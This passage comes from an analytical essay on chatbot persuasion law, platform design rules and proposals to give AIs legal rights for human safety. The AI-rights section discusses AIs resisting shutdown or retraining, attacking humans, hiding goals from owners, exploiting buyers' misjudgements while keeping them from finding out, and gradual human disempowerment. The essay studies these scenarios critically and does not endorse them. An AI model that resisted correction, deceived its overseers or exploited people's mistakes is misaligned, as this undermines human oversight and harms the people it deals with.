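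Neither law bans operators from making a chatbot hard to leave. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required them to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. An adult whose companion chatbot hints every night that it has one more thing to say therefore gets little protection from either law. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human may not help her much, since people in the persuasion experiments already knew they were talking to AI.

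### Whether rules on design restrict speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through damages awards. In Techdirt, Masnick argues that the K.G.M. theory could make Section 230 irrelevant without anyone repealing it. Every search engine ranks results and every forum orders posts, so a lawyer could describe almost any complaint about content as a complaint about design. He quotes law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design choices and decisions about publishing other people's content "illusory".

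Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* reverses Masnick's example of an Instagram full of drying paint. Suppose Instagram kept its most harmful posts but made users tap a button to see each one, sent no notifications and never played videos automatically. Platformer thinks fewer people would be harmed. If so, design and content both contribute to the harm, and the government can limit design without controlling content. For example, a law that stops TikTok from notifying teenagers after midnight doesn't change any of its videos.

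This reply works well for notifications and autoplay but less well for ranking, because a platform that changes its recommendation system also changes which ideas reach people. Platformer accepts that courts should be strict about laws that tell platforms which lawful content they may recommend, because a government could extend a ban on posts about eating disorders to posts by dissidents. R Street fears a similar effect from lawsuits, and adds that large companies can survive years of litigation, while small ones may remove anything controversial.

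An earlier federal case, *Lemmon v. Snap*, shows how a court can keep a claim narrow. Snapchat had a filter that showed users' speed on their photos, and the plaintiffs argued that it encouraged dangerous driving. The court let them sue because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product did not depend on its role as a publisher. R Street would require plaintiffs in such cases to identify a specific design choice, a foreseeable risk, a reasonable precaution and a causal link to the injury. K.G.M. could plausibly meet the first three by pointing to autoplay and an option to turn it off. The causal link is harder to prove because nobody can observe how she would have grown up without autoplay.

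American courts have not settled whether ranking is protected speech. *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* (Law360) reports that a federal judge again refused to block a California law against showing children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. The judge told the companies that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech. *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* (Field, 2026) reports that the three companies sued in November over a newer California law that bans features such as personalised feeds for children under 16.

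### Whether such rules are paternalistic

A rule that doesn't restrict speech may still stop adults from buying or doing what they want. This objection is weaker against the Meta settlement, which covers minors and lets parents lift the main limits. It is stronger against a mandatory two-hour limit for all adults, because many people are content using social media for longer.

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, propose favouring rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and cost everyone else little. They call this asymmetric paternalism. On their test, a rule is worthwhile if

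pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

where p is the share of customers who make the mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, C is the cost to each of the others, I is the cost of running the rule per customer, and ΔΠ is the change in sellers' profits per customer.

Suppose a rule requires a service to remind its 100 subscribers before it renews their subscriptions. Twenty had forgotten they were subscribed, and each saves $60 by cancelling, or $1,200 in total. The other 80 each lose a dollar's worth of time, and the reminders cost $50 to send. If forgotten accounts cost the seller nothing to supply, he loses $1,200 in profit. The rule then fails the test by $130, because it mainly moves money from the seller to his customers. If he had instead been spending $40 of each $60 on meal boxes that nobody ate, he would lose only $400, and the rule would pass by $670.

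So rules that prevent waste tend to pass the test, but a rule that only stops a seller from profiting from people's mistakes can fail it. Someone who supports the reminder in the first case has to argue that forgetful customers have a better claim to the $1,200 than the seller does. The cost to careful customers may also be higher than a dollar if competition had led the seller to pass the money from forgotten accounts on to them in lower prices.

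Regulators can also misjudge who is making a mistake, as Skwire's criticism of Akerlof and Shiller suggests. A rule that customers can easily override limits the harm from such errors. If a platform turned autoplay off by default, people who like it could turn it back on with one tap, while those who had been watching by accident would probably stop sooner. A ban would help the accidental watchers only slightly more and would take the feature away from people who like it.

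EU law already gives online shoppers similar protection against impulse buying. With some exceptions, they can return goods within 14 days without giving a reason. The American cooling-off rule covers sales at people's homes and at temporary locations, but not online sales. In the EU, the kitchen-machine buyer could have returned the machine the next morning and recovered her $300 without having to prove that the seller manipulated her.

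## Whether AI agents that respect human rights could still harm people through trade

All the sellers discussed so far have been people or companies, even where software chose the wording or timing. An AI might one day sell things for itself, keep its earnings and spend them on its own goals. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should allow this, because an AI that can trade with people has less reason to attack them. Their argument assumes that people benefit from the trades they agree to.

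### Why trade might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein consider future AIs that can do most human work, make long-term plans and pursue some goals that people don't share. A company that owned such an AI would rather switch it off or retrain it than let it pursue those goals, so the AI would have reason to resist.

They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. Humans and AIs get 3,000 each if they leave each other alone and 1,000 each if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side holds back (5,000 instead of 3,000) or attacks (1,000 instead of nothing), so both attack.

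A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs private-law rights, the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injury. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay, so nobody trades and each side gets a payoff of 1. Enforcement removes the gain from cheating, and each side then gets a payoff of 3 from every trade.

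A successful attack yields 5,000 and a trade yields each side only 3, but an attack ends trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, so both do better by trading than by attacking.

This works only if neither side can foresee a last trade. If they could, each would want to attack just before it, then just before the trade preceding that, and so on. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but with enough discounting no number of trades is enough. If each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. However patient the two sides are, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too.

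AIs must also keep needing something from people, even once they can do every job better. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might hire people to look after its machines and save its chips for harder work. But an AI that was short of energy would have less reason to keep people around, because people need energy to live.

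Even when AIs hire people, they may pay wages too low to live on, as Filan points out in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 podcast interview. Salib agrees that this could happen.

### When people misjudge a trade

In the interview, Salib says that people want a contract only if they get more out of it than they put in. But they sign because of what they expect to get, which may be more than they receive.

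As an illustration that goes beyond Salib and Goldstein's article, suppose a woman believes she gains 3 from each trade with an AI when she actually gains 0.5. The AI describes its goods accurately, delivers them on time and never threatens her, but it knows that she overrates them.

| After 1,667 rounds | AI's total | Her total |
|---|---|---|
| They neither trade nor attack | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| They trade, as she sees it | 5,001 | 5,001 |
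| They trade, as it really is | 5,001 | 833.5 |

She ends up with half of what she would have had without trading, and on the most straightforward reading of Nozick, nobody has violated her rights. The AI has as much reason as before to keep the peace, because that reason depends on what it earns, not on what she gains. Trade can therefore prevent a war while harming the people who take part.

These trades create value overall, since the two sides together get 3.5 from each trade and only 2 from not trading. Salib and Goldstein call contracts positive-sum and describe both parties as better off, but the total can rise while one party loses. If an AI's gains matter morally as much as a person's, the trades do more good than harm. Her complaint would still stand, just as a theft victim's would if the thief enjoyed the money more than she would have.

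Salib and Goldstein could reply that without trade there would be war. If both sides attack, the buyer gets 1,000, and her total from trade would pass that after 2,000 bad trades. Bad trades may then be worth accepting for the sake of peace. But she would be accepting them unknowingly, and if she found out, she would stop buying. The AI would then earn 1 a round instead of 3, and would need 5,000 rounds to match the gain from an attack. An AI that keeps the peace because trade is profitable therefore has a reason to stop her from finding out.

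People can gain from trade overall even if many of their trades exploit them. If a fifth of a person's trades pay 0.5 and the rest pay 3, she averages 2.5 per trade, compared with 1 if she doesn't trade. She would be better off not trading only if more than four fifths of the trades were bad. However, this assumes that all trades are the same size. Over 1,667 good trades she gains 3,334 more than she would have without trading, so a single purchase that cost her more than that would cancel the entire gain.

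### Goods that buyers cannot check

Filan asks Salib what would happen if a buyer couldn't tell whether an AI had done what she paid for. For example, an AI might supply a vaccine that works at first but kills people five years later. Salib replies that a contract can work even if the seller doesn't care about the result, because the seller expects to pay damages for bad work. The buyer could write safety requirements into the contract, and the time limit for suing usually starts only when she discovers the injury or reasonably could have. He accepts that such rules work imperfectly even between humans.

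They would not work at all if the vaccine killed so many people that no courts were left. A contract not to attack would fail for the same reason. In the trades with a payoff of 0.5, the AI breaks no promise, so the buyer would have no claim under the contract.

Salib and Goldstein mention people who harm themselves by making contracts, but only to explain when AIs should get rights. Most American states let children cancel their contracts, except those for necessities such as food, because children would often agree to foolish bargains. Today's AIs sometimes make such bargains too, and Salib and Goldstein cite a report that a customer talked a chatbot into giving him 80 per cent off an £8,000 order. They suggest granting AIs rights once the AIs can use them to their own benefit.

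An adult who bargains with a far more capable AI may be in a similar position to a child who bargains with an adult. A gap in ability alone does not justify giving the adult the legal protection a child gets, since patients benefit from having doctors who know more than they do. The danger arises when the less capable party cannot check what she is getting and the other party profits from her mistakes. Courts would also struggle to measure how far an AI had outclassed a particular buyer, whereas a child's age is easy to prove.

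A general right for adults to cancel any contract with an AI would also stop trade, because no AI could rely on being paid. A narrower right could cover contracts that are large, hard to reverse or hard to judge, in line with Feinberg's sliding standard. For example, someone might have a month to cancel the sale of her house to an AI, but no right to cancel a film rental.

### Gaining power without breaking the law

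Matthew Barnett, who used to work at the AI research group Epoch, also supports legal rights for AIs. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he argues that an AI without rights has reason to hide any goal its owner dislikes, because the owner can delete or alter the AI. An AI that wanted as many paper clips as possible might have to deceive people to get them. If it could own property, it would do better to earn money and buy paper clips openly. Barnett would combine such rights with some controls on what AIs may do.

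He objects far less to AIs that gain power gradually, through legal rights and voluntary trade, than to AIs that seize it. He compares humanity's future position to that of the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost their dominance as a class, but many prospered by investing in industry. People could likewise live on investments, state benefits, help from relatives, charity, or jobs that customers prefer a human to do.

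Barnett also notes that we let children grow up and become powerful, and argues that we have no good reason to treat an equally sophisticated mind differently because it isn't biological. He would consider it bad if AIs left large numbers of people destitute, even if they acted lawfully, but he thinks automation will create so much wealth that this is unlikely.

One critic replies that more rights would not end deception, because an AI will look for a way around any rule that stops it from getting what it wants, whether the rule forbids it to own property or to start a pandemic that would make it richer. Most people don't look for ways around such rules, partly because they care about fitting in, and the critic sees no reason to expect powerful AIs to care about that.

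Barnett answers that people with very different goals usually live in peace because cooperation serves them better than crime, and that most AIs would face the same incentives. This is a reasonable argument about theft and violence, but these incentives protect people less from harmful sales. An AI that avoids fraud only because it fears punishment has no reason to avoid lawful sales that exploit people's mistakes, whereas a human salesman might be ashamed to sell a lonely widow her fifth kitchen machine.

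Another critic asks what would happen if AIs bought up farmland for other uses until many people could not feed themselves. Each landowner would sell willingly and might get an excellent price. The sales would harm people who took no part in them, but the AIs would have breached no obvious duty to those people, just as the new bakery breached none to its older rival.

People could also lose their investments through ordinary purchases. Suppose a family has $1 million that earns 5 per cent a year, and spends 4 per cent a year on things it values. Its wealth grows by 1 per cent a year and reaches about $1.4 million after 34 years. If the family spends a further 3 per cent a year on purchases it would have refused when thinking clearly, its wealth shrinks by 2 per cent a year, to about $500,000 over the same period. That is little more than a third of what it would otherwise have had, though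 no single purchase was ruinous.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion piece to Salib and Goldstein's article, argues that economic growth would outweigh what AIs take. Even if AIs consumed half of everything, people would have more once the economy was over twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If rights raised growth from 3 to 5 per cent a year, that would take about 36 years. But people would also have to keep their half, and if their share shrank by 2 per cent a year, they would lose all the extra growth. Total output is also a poor measure of benefit here, since a new kitchen machine adds its price to the total whether or not anyone uses it.

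Peace does not guarantee people a large share of resources. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side could then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. But if the AIs had a 90 per cent chance of winning, people could expect only 8 per cent from fighting, and a peaceful division that left them with 10 per cent would still be better for both sides.

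### Gradual disempowerment

The Windfall Trust piece proposes dealing with inequality by taxing large fortunes, including those held by AIs, and redistributing the money. This requires governments that still answer to people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they will. They argue that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that people lose the influence that came with these roles as AI takes them over.

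On this account, people can be harmed without any AI breaking a law or planning a takeover. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can more easily ignore its citizens, who then find it harder to change the rules that favour AI.

This kind of harm can leave everyone worse off even when each person chooses sensibly, as with the students who would rather everyone left TikTok. A shopkeeper may be right to replace her accountant with an AI if it saves her thousands of dollars a year. But if every employer does the same, workers lose the power to bargain or strike, and the shopkeeper's customers may have no wages to spend.

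It is less certain that people lose political influence when others no longer need their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. But most pensioners have working relatives who expect to need a pension themselves, and a society in which hardly anyone works would lack that support. Kulveit and colleagues identify a danger but don't show how quickly it would arrive or whether voters would act in time.

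### What the evidence covers

The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict.

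This evidence somewhat supports the idea that trade gives AIs a reason to keep the peace, though human traders are much closer to each other in ability than people and advanced AIs might be. The studies measured conflict or support for peace, so they provide little evidence about whether the weaker party gets a good bargain, since one group can steadily overpay another even while the two live peacefully for centuries.

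No legal system yet gives AIs the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, so nobody has observed how AIs would use them. The chatbots that steered readers towards sponsored books or raised a shop's sales were working for people. Those results show that AI can influence purchases, but not what an AI would do with profits of its own. Barnett's forecast of abundance and the warning from Kulveit and colleagues are untested arguments about the future.

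### What might protect people

Competition among AI sellers would help in some cases. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a buyer values some goods at 6 and pays 3 for them, while the seller would get only 1 from keeping them. If the goods are really worth 3.5 to her, she is left with 0.5. If rival AIs drive the price down to 1.5, she is left with 2, which again makes trading better for her than not trading. If the goods are worth nothing to her, competition can't make the trade worthwhile.

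Lower prices also give an AI less reason to stay peaceful. An AI that earns 1.5 from each trade needs 3,334 trades to earn more than it would by attacking, twice as many as before. And AIs that appear to compete may be copies of the same system. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs an unrestricted right to copy themselves, partly because the copies might easily coordinate.

Reputation protects buyers who can tell that a seller has let them down. Filan suggests that it could support many small trades even without courts. Salib thinks that it works best when the same people trade repeatedly, and that large economies also need law. However, a buyer who never discovers her loss will not warn anyone. An AI could also escape a bad reputation by trading under a new name, unless the law required each AI to have a lasting identity.

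An AI adviser that worked only for the buyer could help her notice such losses. Suppose half of the trades she is offered are worth 3 to her and half are worth 0.5, refusing a trade is worth 1, and she can't tell the good trades from the bad. If she accepts them all, she averages 1.75. An adviser that stops 80 per cent of the bad trades, but also 10 per cent of the good ones, raises her average only to 1.85, because she loses four times as much by missing a good trade as she gains by avoiding a bad one. If each bad trade is instead worth −5, the same adviser raises her average from −1 to 1.3. Advice is therefore most valuable for purchases that could do serious damage.

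The adviser would have to be nearly as capable as the seller and hard to fool. That is hard to achieve, since the AI agents in *DECEPTICON* were easier to fool than people. The adviser would also have to be loyal to the buyer, so it could not take commissions from sellers or be trained only on the buyer's approval. The law could ban such commissions and require the adviser to put the buyer's interests first, as it requires of lawyers and trustees.

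The law could regulate AI sellers directly by attaching duties to their rights. Salib and Goldstein point out that a fine cannot deter an AI that owns nothing and already expects its owner to switch it off. Once an AI has property and contracts, courts can fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business, as they can bar a dishonest lawyer from practising. They propose duties mainly to stop AIs from becoming too powerful, for example by forbidding them to improve their own abilities without human oversight.

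The same approach could support a duty not to sell people things that the AI has good reason to believe they would regret buying. An AI that predicts regret to choose its offers could not claim ignorance, and the law could require it to keep those predictions for inspectors. Salib and Goldstein already propose requiring AIs to record how they use computing power, and they oppose giving AIs broad privacy rights.

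The fines would have to be large. If an AI earns 3 by making a harmful sale and 1 by not making it, and inspectors catch one such sale in ten, the fine must be more than 20 for the AI to do better on average by not selling.

People could also limit their dealings with AI sellers in advance. A woman might tell her bank to block payments to AIs above $200 a month, and to wait a week before carrying out any request to raise the limit. Bad purchases could then cost her at most $2,400 a year unless she raised the limit. Without the delay, a seller might talk her into raising it during the same conversation. The bank has to enforce the limit because a promise to herself would give her little protection against a persuasive seller.

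Such a limit would protect more people if banks applied it by default. It would also block some good purchases, though someone who expected to gain from them could ask for a higher limit a week ahead. Such limits would not stop AIs from buying farmland or employers from replacing their staff. Only rules that apply to everyone, such as taxes on AI wealth or limits on how much land an AI may own, could prevent those losses, and people would need to adopt these rules while governments still depended on public support.
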